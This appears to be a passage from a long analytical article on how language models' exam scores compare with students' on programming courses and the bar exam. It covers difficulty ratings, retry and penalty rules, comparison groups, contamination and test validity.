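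The result is also unlikely to be pure chance. There are 168 ways to divide eight problems into groups of five, two and one. One of them matches the students' order perfectly, and one reverses it. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur in 2 of 168 cases, or 1.2%, which is the p-value that Yan and colleagues report.

But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with only eight problems, most of it comes from one weak model. Yan and colleagues mention that the same models passed and failed problems 6 and 7, so a single model must have failed both. The other nine all solved the first seven problems. Without the weak model, the correlation falls to 0.58, and agreement that strong would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

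Stronger models would make this worse, because their results can't show which problems are harder if every model solves them all. In *PerfArena* (2026), which tests models on problems from the practice site LeetCode, GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of the easy problems and 99% of the hard ones. The much weaker GPT-5.4 mini solved 99% of the easy problems and 73% of the hard ones. A teacher using models to find the hard problems would learn more from the weaker model.

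Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found the same problem outside programming. They had 21 models answer questions from four sets, covering medicine, English reading and the American SAT, and estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right. These estimates had rank correlations of between 0.13 and 0.39 with difficulty for real students. The correlation was lowest for the medical questions. Of the third that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models.

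### The difficulty index

To separate the tied problems, Yan and colleagues combined the pass rate with two other signs of difficulty:

index = 0.6 × share of models that failed + 0.2 × (average attempts / 5) + 0.2 × (running time / time limit)

Each of the last two fractions has a maximum of 1. For problem 7, one model in ten failed, the others needed one attempt each, and their programs used 86.3% of the time limit on average:

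0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 / 5) + 0.2 × 0.863 = 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.173 ≈ 0.273

Problem 6 had the same pass rate as problem 7, but its index was only 0.176 because its programs ran much faster. Most of problem 7's index therefore comes from running time. A slow correct program can be a sign of a hard problem, because a student's simpler method may well exceed the time limit.

The index had a rank correlation of −0.905 with the students' pass rate. The sign is negative because a higher index should go with fewer students solving the problem. Yan and colleagues conclude that attempts and running time add information that the models' pass rate lacks. They clearly did for problem 5, which every model solved but only a quarter of the students did. The models made two failed submissions before solving it and their programs were fairly slow, so the index rates it harder than the other four problems that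 every model solved.

The index was less accurate among those four problems. It ranked problem 2 as harder than problems 3 and 4, although more students solved it, because the models' programs for problem 2 happened to use about a quarter of the time limit. The students' results put problems 2, 3 and 4 in the reverse order. The pass rate alone made no such mistakes because it did not separate the problems.

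The weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are a judgement, but Yan and colleagues also tried three other sets, with the weight on failures between 0.4 and 0.7. The order of the eight problems, recalculated from the table, is the same with each set.

### Same order, different level

The problems had the same order of difficulty for both groups, but the models solved far more of them. All ten models solved problem 5, compared with 25% of the students. Nine of the ten models solved problems 6 and 7, compared with six students (5%) for problem 6 and two (1.7%) for problem 7.

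One model failed both of those problems and only ChatGPT solved problem 8, so ChatGPT solved all eight problems, eight models solved seven, and the weakest solved five. The students averaged 3.8. No student solved problem 8, so any student who solved seven must have solved problem 7, and at most two students can have done that. Nine of the ten models therefore did at least as well as the best students.

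According to Yan and colleagues, a model that has found the right algorithm can turn it into working code with less effort than a student can. A student with the same idea still has to write the program, debug it, and decide whether it is worth the time, all under exam pressure. The submission records fit this explanation. Only three of the 120 students submitted anything for problem 8, so its pass rate was zero partly because students chose to spend their time on other problems. Some of the other 117 might have solved it with another hour.

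The repair rounds helped the models too. ChatGPT solved problem 8 on its third attempt, and no model solved it on the first. On problem 6, the nine successful models made eight failed submissions between them. The students could also resubmit, but each repair used up exam time.

A teacher could therefore use the models' results to guess which problems would be hardest, but not how many students would solve them. Every model solved problems 1 and 5, for example, but nearly the whole class solved problem 1, while three quarters failed problem 5.

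### Rating problems without solving them

Having ten models solve an exam takes a lot of work, so Yan and colleagues also tried an easier method. They gave one model each problem with its constraints and a reference solution, and asked it to rate the difficulty from 1 to 5 without submitting any code. The model was labelled GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers reached it through a third-party service and can't confirm that it was OpenAI's model.

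They did this for 79 problems from the final exams of 11 parallel classes, including the eight problems above. The rank correlation between the rating and the students' pass rate was −0.871.

| Rating | Problems | Students who solved them | Students who never tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 88.3% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 26 | 59.6% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 25 | 20.5% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 10 | 6.5% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5% | 85.8% |

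This is better evidence than the eight-problem experiment, because there are ten times as many problems and the ratings cover the whole scale. Teachers usually put the hard problems last, so students may fail them because they run out of time. When Yan and colleagues adjusted for a problem's position and for differences between the exams, the failure rate still rose by about 23 percentage points with each extra rating level, compared with 25 before the adjustment. The ratings therefore reflect more than position, although 11 exams are too few for a precise estimate.

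A correlation of this size is unusual. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.69, across 1,000 problems from the contest site Codeforces, between a model's estimate of how long a person would need and the site's difficulty score. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, got 0.44 and 0.49 when Claude Opus 5 rated the difficulty of questions from two medical licensing exams. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) reports almost no relation (0.06) between students' results in data science courses at Drexel University and the difficulty labels that two small models gave to multiple-choice questions they had generated.

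The spread in difficulty probably explains part of this. At Peking University, almost everyone failed some problems and almost no one failed others, which makes the problems easier to rank by difficulty. At Drexel, about 70% of the questions drew no wrong answers, so there was very little variation in difficulty to predict. Medical exam writers also follow guidelines that remove long-winded wording and misleading details, so the text contains fewer clues to how hard a question is.

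The reference solution may also have helped, since it shows how long the program is and which algorithm it needs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also supplied the correct answers, and GPT-5's ratings still correlated with student difficulty at only 0.34 on average. The older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, so a model that is better at answering questions is not necessarily better at judging how hard they are for students.

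### Why the introductory course is the weak case

The ratings worked much less well for the university's first programming course, Introduction to Computing B. Yan and colleagues had the same model rate 106 problems from 16 final exams that one teacher set between 2008 and 2025. The correlation between the ratings and the pass rates was −0.552. Across the 16 exams, the correlation between the average rating and the average pass rate was −0.063, practically zero.

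Inconsistent ratings are not the main cause. The set contained 13 pairs of identical problems, and in five of them the model rated the two copies one level apart, even at temperature 0. But replacing both ratings with their average, or keeping only one copy, hardly changed the correlation.

Yan and colleagues attribute the weak result mainly to differences between the groups of students. In three of the years, domestic and international students sat separate exams with many problems in common:

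| Exam | Average rating | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, domestic | 2.33 | 67% |
| 2020, international | 2.57 | 35% |
| 2021, domestic | 2.67 | 69% |
| 2021, international | 2.50 | 38% |
| 2022, domestic | 2.83 | 65% |
| 2022, international | 2.83 | 30% |

The domestic students' pass rate was about twice as high every year, although the ratings were similar. A model given only the problem has no information about who will take the exam.

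The international exams don't fully explain the weak correlation, which is still only about −0.20 across the other 13 exams. The year of the exam also seems to matter. The average pass rate was below 45% on all five exams up to 2017 and above 48% on all eight later ones, with no comparable fall in the ratings. The students may have arrived with more programming experience, or the teaching may have improved, but the published data aren't enough to tell which.

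The exams also differed little in average rating, with 13 of the 16 between 2.5 and 2.9. Average ratings for the exams of the 11 parallel classes ranged more widely, from 1.6 to 3.4, and their correlation with the students' overall result was −0.59.

Even in the parallel classes, an average rating could mislead. The exam with the eight problems described above had the highest average, 3.4, but its students had the fifth-best result of the 11 classes because most of them could solve four of the problems. Another exam had a moderate average of 2.6 but contained 13 problems, and its students solved only 26% of them. The model read each problem separately, so the average did not reflect the time pressure.

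### Problems the students had already practised

Some of the exam problems came unchanged from the online judge's practice bank, where students could have solved them before the exam. This applied to 12 of the 79 problems, including all eight in one class's exam. The model didn't know which they were. Yan and colleagues expected them to be easier in practice than they looked, so they reduced the ratings by a quarter:

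adjusted rating = rating × (1 − 0.25)

For the exam made up entirely of practice problems, this adjustment lowered the average rating from 2.5 to 1.875. But it made the predictions slightly worse, weakening the correlation with the pass rate over all 79 problems from −0.871 to −0.857. A reduction of 40% weakened it further, to −0.780. Students solved 36.6% of the practice problems on average and 42.8% of the others, although the two sets of problems had similar ratings. Most of the practice problems were in one exam, so the class that took it may have been weaker, or many of its students may never have opened those problems.

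*Superficial Code-guise* (Fowler and Zilles, 2021) tested introductory Python students at the University of Illinois on homework questions, altered versions of them, and entirely new questions in their exams. An altered version might ask for the sum of the first five numbers in a list instead of the last three. Students always scored highest on the homework questions, but they did not consistently do better on the altered versions than on the new questions, which suggests that some of them remembered a particular answer without being able to adapt it. *Quickly Producing "Isomorphic" Exercises* (2024), a later study of introductory Python over several semesters, found that scores were typically 5 to 11 percentage points higher on versions that students could find in their study materials than on new variants.

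Jarrah and Itani (2026), in *Impact of reusing question banks on test integrity and student learning*, found no such benefit from exposure alone in a construction management course where quizzes and exams shared questions, although students who learned from the practice questions did better in the exam. This may be why the practice bank made so little visible difference at Peking University. A useful adjustment would require data on which students had solved the practice problems, but the bank shows only which problems were available to them.

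A model's rank against students also depends on whether the students have practised the questions. If half the marks in an exam come from practised questions, and practice raises students' scores on those by 8 points, the class average rises by 4 points and a model with an unchanged score may drop several places. The same problems may also be in the model's training data, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT could have been trained on public problems from the online judge.

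### No grades from the ratings

Yan and colleagues rule out using the ratings to judge individual students or adjust grades automatically. Their data show how an automatic adjustment could go wrong. If the university raised marks in line with an exam's average rating, the class whose exam had eight problems would get the largest bonus despite doing better than most of the others. The class with 13 problems would get a much smaller bonus, although it had the second-worst result. The domestic and international students in the 2022 introductory course would get the same bonus because their exams had the same average rating.

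Judging individual students would be even less reliable, because the pass rates describe whole classes and don't show why a particular student failed a problem. Yan and colleagues want teachers to treat the ratings as warnings, for example of a high risk that many students will skip a problem, and to make the final judgement themselves. They also want students to be told when a course uses AI in this way.

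## How retries, penalties and the comparison group set the rank

Codex had up to ten submissions per question in Auckland, while the Tartu chatbots had only one. A model's score depends heavily on such rules, and its rank also depends on the students it is compared with.

### What ten submissions are worth

Assume that every draw for a question has the same chance p of passing all the tests, however the other draws turn out. The chance that the first k draws fail and the next one passes is then p(1 − p)^k. Under the Auckland rule, with its 5% penalty, that pass earns a fraction 1 − 0.05k of the marks. With up to ten draws, the model can expect

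expected fraction = sum over k = 0 to 9 of p(1 − p)^k × (1 − 0.05k)

For p = 0.3, the sum begins

0.3 × 1 + 0.21 × 0.95 + 0.147 × 0.90 + 0.103 × 0.85 + … ≈ 0.87

With a single submission, the same model would expect only 0.30. The table gives the expected fraction for other values of p and other rules, with no upper limit on the 10% penalty:

| Chance that one draw passes | One submission | Three, 5% penalty | Ten, 5% penalty | Ten, 10% penalty |
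|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The number of submissions matters much more than the size of the penalty. At p = 0.3, doubling the penalty lowers the model's score by about 10 percentage points, but removing the nine retries lowers it by 57. Retries also narrow the gap between models. A model with p = 0.9 leads one with p = 0.3 by 60 points when each has one submission, but by only 12 when each has ten.

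The formula works for one question with a known p, but it overestimates the marks if p is an average over an exam whose questions vary in difficulty. With formatting slips forgiven, Codex solved ten of the 23 Auckland questions on the first draw, an average of 0.43. If p had been 0.43 on every question, Codex would have earned about 93% of the marks and would almost certainly have solved all 23. It earned 78% and left four unsolved because it had almost no chance on some questions. In the extreme case, a model that always solves three questions out of ten and never solves the other seven averages 0.3 but gains nothing from retries.

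Ten draws can also share a flaw. In the working group's 2023 runs, all ten of GPT-3.5's programs for one Rainfall wording ignored the days with negative readings. With p = 0.3, ten failures in a row would happen less than 3% of the time, so the wording probably led GPT-3.5 to solve the wrong problem almost every time, which put p close to zero. Draws can influence one another directly if the researcher asks for all of them in the same chat, because the earlier wrong answers are then part of the input for the next one.

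The two published Auckland ranks allow a rough estimate of how far Codex would have fallen with one submission per question. Sixteen students scored above its 78%, and three scored above GPT-4's 97%. A bell curve that fits both ranks has a mean of about 64% and a standard deviation of about 19 points. If only its first answer to each question had counted, Codex would have scored between 40% and 51%, which on this curve is between the 11th and 25th percentile, or roughly 54th to 64th place instead of 17th. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but Codex would probably have fallen from the top quarter of the class to near the bottom quarter.

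### Students had retries too

Giving Codex one submission and the students several would be unfair. But students who had seen the failed test usually had a better chance on their second submission, while Codex's chance stayed the same.

Retries used up the students' exam time. If a test has 12 questions and lasts 150 minutes, each question gets 12.5 minutes on average. Nine wrong submissions at three minutes each would take 27 minutes, enough for two other questions. Most students would give up on the question well before that, while Codex could make all ten attempts on every question without running out of time.

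As with the Rainfall problem, comparing first submissions or showing the model each failed test would be fairer. Both methods require the students' submission records, which marking software such as CodeRunner can keep.

The same records would show how much the penalty affects the rank. Codex lost 3.8 of 45 marks to penalties, so it would have scored about 87% with no penalty and about 70% with double the penalty. The students' scores would also have changed, but Codex made at least 30 wrong submissions on questions it later solved, probably more than a careful student did, so a heavier penalty might well have lowered its rank.

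Time limits favour models in other exams too. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, mentions that GPT-4 completed the American bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, in six minutes, while people get 12 hours. The Tartu course's rules for spring 2026 (University of Tartu, *Kontrolltööde üldreeglid*) do not allow late submissions. Unlike a chatbot, a student with a nearly finished program therefore has to decide whether to risk one more change.

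### Slips and missing files

A model's score depends on which of its failures count. GPT-4 scored 45.4% on the Air Force Academy exercises before the working group removed those with missing material or faulty tests, and 74.1% afterwards. Its score rises to 86.8% if the marker also forgives the wrong structure or an unexpected library. One of the removed exercises told students to print the items of a given list, but the published collection did not include the list.

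The group also made smaller repairs. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often put formatting symbols around their code that would have stopped it from running, so the researchers removed them automatically. On the APPS problems, many correct outputs failed at first because Windows and other systems end a line with different characters. *The Robots are Here* describes all these repairs, so readers can judge them. Most seem fair, since the students had the missing files and would never have submitted stray formatting symbols. Forgiving the wrong structure is more doubtful, because a student who returned a value instead of printing it would have lost marks.

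### Prompt wording

An instruction in the prompt can prevent such failures. In a trial run on APPS, many of the models' programs failed because they defined a function where the tests expected a program that reads input. The working group then added a sentence telling the models to read input and not define a function.

The best measurement of what wording can do to a percentile comes from the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gave GPT-4 the 200 multiple-choice questions that make up half of the exam's score. One prompt only asked the model to answer the question. The other told it that it was taking the bar exam, specified a format and included several sample questions with explained answers. Martínez ran each version five times:

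| | Plain prompt | Tailored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 70.9% | 79.5% |
| Percentile among July candidates | 70th | 95th |
| Percentile among first-time candidates | 64th | 87th |
| Percentile among those who passed | 48th | 82nd |

A gain of less than nine percentage points moved GPT-4 up by 25 percentile points among the July candidates, because many of them scored in that range. Temperature made no significant difference. Across five temperatures and two other prompts, the average score stayed between 75.0% and 76.6%.

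It's debatable which prompt is fairer. Bar exam candidates study sample questions with answers, so the tailored prompt gives GPT-4 help that they also get. But Bordt and von Luxburg had a good reason to keep their prompts plain in Tübingen. A researcher who keeps improving a prompt on the exam itself will end up with one that suits those particular questions. Testing the tailored prompt on new exam questions would show how much of the gain was real.

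### One run or many

A short exam leaves a lot to luck. Take ten questions worth two marks each and a model that has an even chance on each of them. With one submission per question, the standard deviation of its total is

2 × √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 marks out of 20

or 16 percentage points. In about two thirds of runs, the model would get between four and six questions right. On the rough curve for the Auckland class, 40% is at the 11th percentile and 60% at the 42nd, so two honest researchers who ran the same model once each could publish very different ranks.

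Retries reduce this spread. Under the Auckland rule, the same model would average 95% with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, because ten draws nearly always include a success. Codex's 78% is therefore probably less variable than a single-submission score, although a question it solved only once in 20 draws could still have passed or failed.

Repeating the exam and averaging the scores gives a more reliable result. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the average of ten runs would typically be about 5 points off, and the average of 25 runs about 3. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of security flaws in C++ code, had each model write three programs per task because one program may misrepresent what the model usually does. Three runs are enough to show that a score is very unstable, but too few to determine a rank in the middle of a class, where many students have similar scores.

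Averaging a model's score over several runs can also mislead, since each student sits the exam once. A model that scores 100% in half its runs and 40% in the other half averages 70%, a score it never gets. Ranking each run against the students separately would show that the model is sometimes top of the class and sometimes near the bottom.

### Who is in the comparison group

Codex's rank means little without knowing how many students were in the comparison group and how they were selected. The 71 Auckland students were those who had completed both tests. If ten others had taken the first test, scored below Codex and dropped out, including them would have left Codex in 17th place but moved it from the 77th to the 80th percentile. If instead 17 of the 71 had failed and the researchers had counted only the other 54, Codex would still have been 17th, but at the 70th percentile.

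Classes also change from year to year. At the University of California, Berkeley, more than 35% of students failed the introductory course CS 10 in spring 2026, according to the student newspaper The Daily Californian. Slashdot, which quotes the newspaper's figures, reports that no more than 10% failed in spring 2024 or spring 2025. The department's guidelines suggest that 7% of students in such courses get a D or an F.

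The same score ranks higher in a weaker class. On the Auckland curve, Codex's 78% is at the 77th percentile. If the class average were 10 points lower, 78% would be at about the 90th percentile, or roughly 8th place. Someone comparing only the two ranks might conclude that the model had improved.

The Berkeley failures don't show that exam scores fell by nearly that much. Dan Garcia, who taught the course, mainly blames a "vast increase in academic dishonesty" involving chatbots, and some students failed because staff caught them cheating. A student can get an F for cheating on homework and still do well in the exam. But if students who leave their homework to a chatbot learn less, their scores in supervised exams will fall, and chatbots will rank higher partly because they have made the class weaker. Students may also be arriving less prepared. Bendell (2026), in *UC students are increasingly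 failing introductory math courses*, reports that the number of first-year University of California students failing those courses has doubled in five years, though that is mathematics rather than programming.

Keeping the students fixed is the cleanest way to measure a model's progress. Lepp and Kaimre did this in Tartu when they compared the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 with the same class. Researchers need a new class to find out how models compare with today's students.

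### How GPT-4's bar exam percentile fell from 90 to 45

The bar exam shows how much the group can matter when the score stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4's score was 298 out of 400, and most of the states that use the exam require 270 to pass. Martínez took the 298 as given and compared it with four groups:

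| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from tables that Illinois published for its own, very similar exam. Many people who fail in July try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score was about 264 in February 2019, against about 282 in a typical July, so a score of 298 ranks much higher in February.

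No one publishes the distribution of scores for first-time candidates, so Martínez estimated it. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the essays to have about the same average, so the average for the whole exam is about 287.6. Martínez derived a standard deviation of about 35 from New York's pass rate, assuming a bell curve. GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

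On the same curve, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and fail. Removing them gives GPT-4's place among those who passed:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

Martínez's abstract gives 48th for this group, but the arithmetic supports the 45th in the results.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as preferring first-time candidates in general, and those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. The second choice lowers GPT-4's percentile because it excludes everyone who failed. A score of exactly 270 would be enough for a licence but would be at about the zeroth percentile of that group. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, as Martínez acknowledges, so a high percentile means less on the bar exam than on an exam where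 every mark counts towards a grade.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. They had mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote, taken from a recent table, and it was about right for February candidates. The figure became misleading when OpenAI repeated it without naming the group. "Top 10% of test takers" sounds like it means everyone who takes the exam, and the July figure of 68th is much closer for that group.

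The essay percentiles are less certain than the others because the markers had no official scoring guide, had no training in marking this exam, and at first knew which answers were GPT-4's. If they were too generous by 9 points out of 200, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates. The finding that GPT-4 passed is much more certain than any of the percentiles, because its score was 28 points above the threshold and an error of 9 points would not change the result.

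### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the exam questions or near copies of them, so the model may recall answers that students had to work out. How much this raises its score depends on the retry rule. Suppose that questions worth four marks in a 20-mark exam have leaked, and that the model's chance of answering each correctly in one submission rises from 0.3 to 1. With one submission per question, it gains 2.8 marks on average. Under the Auckland rule it gains only 0.5, because retries would have earned it most of those marks anyway.

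Several kinds of evidence can reveal contamination. A model may do much better on questions published before its training data ends than on equally hard questions published later. It may reproduce the second half of a question, down to the names and numbers, when given the first half. It may also keep giving the old answer after someone has changed a detail that should change the answer. If the training data is open, researchers can search it for the questions. A negative result is weaker evidence, since a model can benefit from a question it cannot recite.

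Bordt and von Luxburg gave ChatGPT the Tübingen exam on the day it was held, so the model can't have trained on it. They had also written the exam before they thought of the experiment, so they had not chosen questions to suit a model. However, because similar exercises with solutions are all over the internet, Bordt and von Luxburg warn against concluding that ChatGPT understands computer science.

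The first ChatGPT, tested at McGill, and Codex, tested in Auckland, also probably hadn't trained on the questions they were given. Newer models may have trained on either set, and the Peking models may have trained on some of theirs.

Near copies of exam questions are harder to judge than leaked papers, because students practise on similar questions too. Every introductory course asks for a function that counts or adds up certain items in a list, and students have practised dozens of them. It would be odd to hold the same practice against a model, but the model has seen far more examples and has more access to them during the exam. Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because its training has stored so much of the material. A rank from such an exam can still show how well the model does the task, but it is a poorer guide to how the model would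 do on questions unlike any it has seen.

Fresh questions avoid most of these problems, and teachers already write them every term. A researcher could run the models on the day of the exam, as in Tübingen, and publish the questions afterwards.

### What a study must report

*The Robots are Here* asks researchers to publish their prompts and model settings, because missing details had made earlier experiments hard to repeat. A reader who wants to interpret a rank needs more than that:

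- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, the settings, the prompts, and any tools the model could use
- the number of submissions allowed, what the model saw after a failure, and its score on first submissions alone
- the penalty, the treatment of formatting slips, and the score without any human corrections
- the number of complete runs and the score from each
- the size of the comparison group, who was left out, and the full list of student scores without names
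- the students' time limit, permitted materials and rules for resubmitting
- when each question first became public, and when the model's training data ends

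## What a model's score says about student ability

A study can report all of these details and still leave open what the score means. When a student writes a correct `count_odd`, teachers usually take it as a sign that the student can probably also work out what a similar program does, find a mistake in one and explain it to a classmate. A model may give an identical answer, but it is less clear what else the model can do. This is a question of validity, which is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score.

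### Kane's chain of assumptions

According to Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, anyone who relies on a score should first state what they claim it means and then check the assumptions behind that claim. The same exam can therefore support one claim and fail to support another. Nelson, Hu and colleagues, in *Towards validity for a formative assessment for language-specific program tracing skills*, apply Kane's approach to programming exams. The argument has four steps:

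| Step | Assumption about a student | Does it hold for a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark fairly reflects the answers | Yes, if the researchers apply the same rules |
| Generalization | The student would do about as well on a similar paper | Only repeated runs and new questions can show this |
| Extrapolation | The student can also do related tasks outside the exam | The supporting evidence comes from students |
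| Use | The mark is a good basis for a decision, such as admission to the next course | Nobody is making that decision about the model |

Most of the trouble comes from extrapolating from a score for writing programs to other skills. For students, decent evidence links writing short programs to other skills, and *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reviews much of it. In 2001, an international group gave programming problems to students who had supposedly learned enough to solve them, and the average score was about 20%. A follow-up study found that most of the students' difficulties came from weaknesses in more basic skills. A 2008 study of 38 students found that two of these skills, tracing loops (working out by hand what they do) and explaining code, together accounted for 46% of the variation in marks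 for writing code, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.68.

Fowler and colleagues repeated this work with more than 600 students on four exams. They also found that tracing, explaining and writing were strongly correlated, but they could not tell which skill students need first, because 29 diagrams of which skill predicts which tied for the best fit across the four exams. Teachers need to know the order to plan a course, but an examiner can treat one skill as a sign of the others without knowing it.

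The correlation between tracing and writing code makes sense given how students work. They read examples, write something that doesn't work, trace it to find out why, and fix it. A student who can't trace will struggle to get to a working program. A model produces its answer token by token after training on a vast amount of finished code. It may use something like tracing along the way, but neither the finished program nor a correlation measured among students can show whether it does.

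Kane's approach is less helpful for defining "programming ability". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, raises this objection about tests of abstract abilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben prefers an older approach, from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which defines an ability by its links with other abilities and with test results. For programming, these would include the links between writing, tracing and explaining code. Anyone who claims that a model has programming ability would then have to show that it has the related skills too.

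### "The model is better at these questions than most students"

Direct comparisons with students give good evidence that models can score among the top of an introductory programming class. GPT-4 outscored all but three of the 71 Auckland students, and at Peking University nine of ten models did at least as well as the best students in the class. Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues (2025) write more broadly in *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* that a model "would rank among the top performers in CS1 assessments".

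The broader claim assumes that results on one exam carry over to another, which is not guaranteed even for students. Nelson and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.57 between two general introductory programming tests that differed in many of their questions. At that correlation, a student at the 84th percentile on one test would be expected to place at about the 71st on the other. A model's percentile could shift as much, or more if it had seen one of the exams in training.

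Still, models have now beaten most students in Auckland, Tartu and Beijing, on exams with different questions, languages and marking rules. As of 2026, the strongest models are very probably better than most students at exams made up of short programming questions, though their exact rank remains uncertain.

### "The model understands programming better than they do"

People who claim that a model understands programming because it scores well on exams can fairly complain of a double standard. A university accepts a good exam mark as evidence that a student understands programming, without looking inside the student's head, and they can ask why a model with a better mark should need further evidence.

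Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, answer that test designers check what a score means only for a particular group of people. They compare giving such a test to a model with attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Before anyone compares the two groups on the same scale, they want evidence of measurement invariance:

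F(X | ability = y, group = g) = F(X | ability = y)

Here X is the mark on a question, and F describes how likely each mark is. The equation means that a student and a model with the same ability are equally likely to get any given mark.

The Tübingen algorithms exam gives a rough idea of what a failure would look like. GPT-4's total almost matched the students' average, so by total marks they were about equally able. But GPT-4 scored zero on two questions where the students averaged more than half marks, and about twice their average on the grid problem. Individual students have uneven marks too, and GPT-4 took the exam only once, so this is far from a proper test. Still, GPT-3.5 did well and badly on the same questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

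An uneven profile matters because examiners choose questions with human mistakes in mind. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* makes this point with what it calls keystone questions.

People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of familiar ways, so a few well-chosen questions can catch nearly all of them. A model could misunderstand it in some other way and still answer every one of those questions correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports high rates of such failures, although its examples come from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases rather than programming. In Tartu, chatbots wrote working programs with interfaces and then made false statements about what an interface can contain, though plenty of students could probably do the same.

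An exam that only asks for short programs also covers a small part of what people mean by understanding. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines content validity as how well a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. The obvious remedy is to test models on the other aspects directly. At McGill in 2023, ChatGPT did far better at writing code than at conceptual questions, so its code scores were a very misleading guide to how well it handled concepts. By 2026, it earned nearly full marks on the Tartu exam, much of which covered concepts and explanations.

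If "understands" just means being able to write, trace, explain and debug short programs, the best current models and most first-year students probably understand programming. But the evidence has to come from tests of each of those skills, because a high rank on a code-writing exam wasn't enough in 2023 and still isn't.

### "Students ranked below it have learned little"

Thirteen of the Auckland students scored between Codex and GPT-4. They ranked above the best model until GPT-4 took the tests in 2023, and below it afterward. Their marks and what they had learned did not change, so ranking below a model does not mean that a student learned little.

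Students can learn a good deal and still get a low mark. Nelson and colleagues point out that a single programming question may require 10 to 20 concepts, and that learners have received a zero because they did not know one operator, such as the remainder operator, the `%` in `count_odd`. A student who thinks that `%` gives a percentage might write the function, loop, condition and counter correctly and still fail every test that contains an odd number. Under all-or-nothing marking, that student gets the same mark as a student who wrote nothing.

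Learning is a change in ability, and one exam measures only students' ability at the end of the course. A student who started with no experience and scored 60% may have learned more than one who could already program and scored 85%. To measure the change, a teacher would need a comparable test from the start of the course, and the Auckland study had none.

Employers may have little reason to pay a person who writes short programs less well than a model does, since anyone can get such a program from the model for almost nothing. But this concerns the price of the skill, not the student's ability. Students in a first course are also still learning to program, and most of what they learn there prepares them for something harder.

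### "The exam no longer measures students"

In a supervised exam, a model's high score mostly doesn't weaken a student's mark as evidence of ability, because a student without access to a model has to do the same work for that mark as in 2020. Rajiv Vohra, an economist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald that AI does not seem to be a problem in exams held in person (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*, 2026).

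Sylvia Kuo, a colleague of Vohra's, has seen exam scores fall in the last year, although the exams' content has stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She suspects that students are no longer doing the learning themselves. If so, the exams are measuring students rather well, and show a decline that homework would have hidden.

The claim is much stronger for unsupervised work. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large university in Texas. In courses with a lot of writing and programming assignments, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT came out, mainly because of unsupervised homework. A course grade that combines homework with exams may therefore no longer mean what it used to, even if the exam score still does.

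Even in a supervised exam, a mark for writing code could be a poorer guide to the other skills of students who learn with a model, because they may read a lot of code and write very little. Fowler and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed, from students who had learned to read and write code at the same time. Repeating the study with current students would show whether the correlations still hold.

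### Passing without knowing the subject

The teachers who first tested Codex in Auckland worried that somebody who could not program might pass by using it. This could happen whatever the model understands, as long as its answers earn marks when a person with little knowledge submits them.

The comparisons with students are good evidence because the researchers often did only what a beginner could do. In Tartu, Lepp and Kaimre just pasted in the questions and took the first answer, and 28 of the chatbots' 30 programs would have passed.

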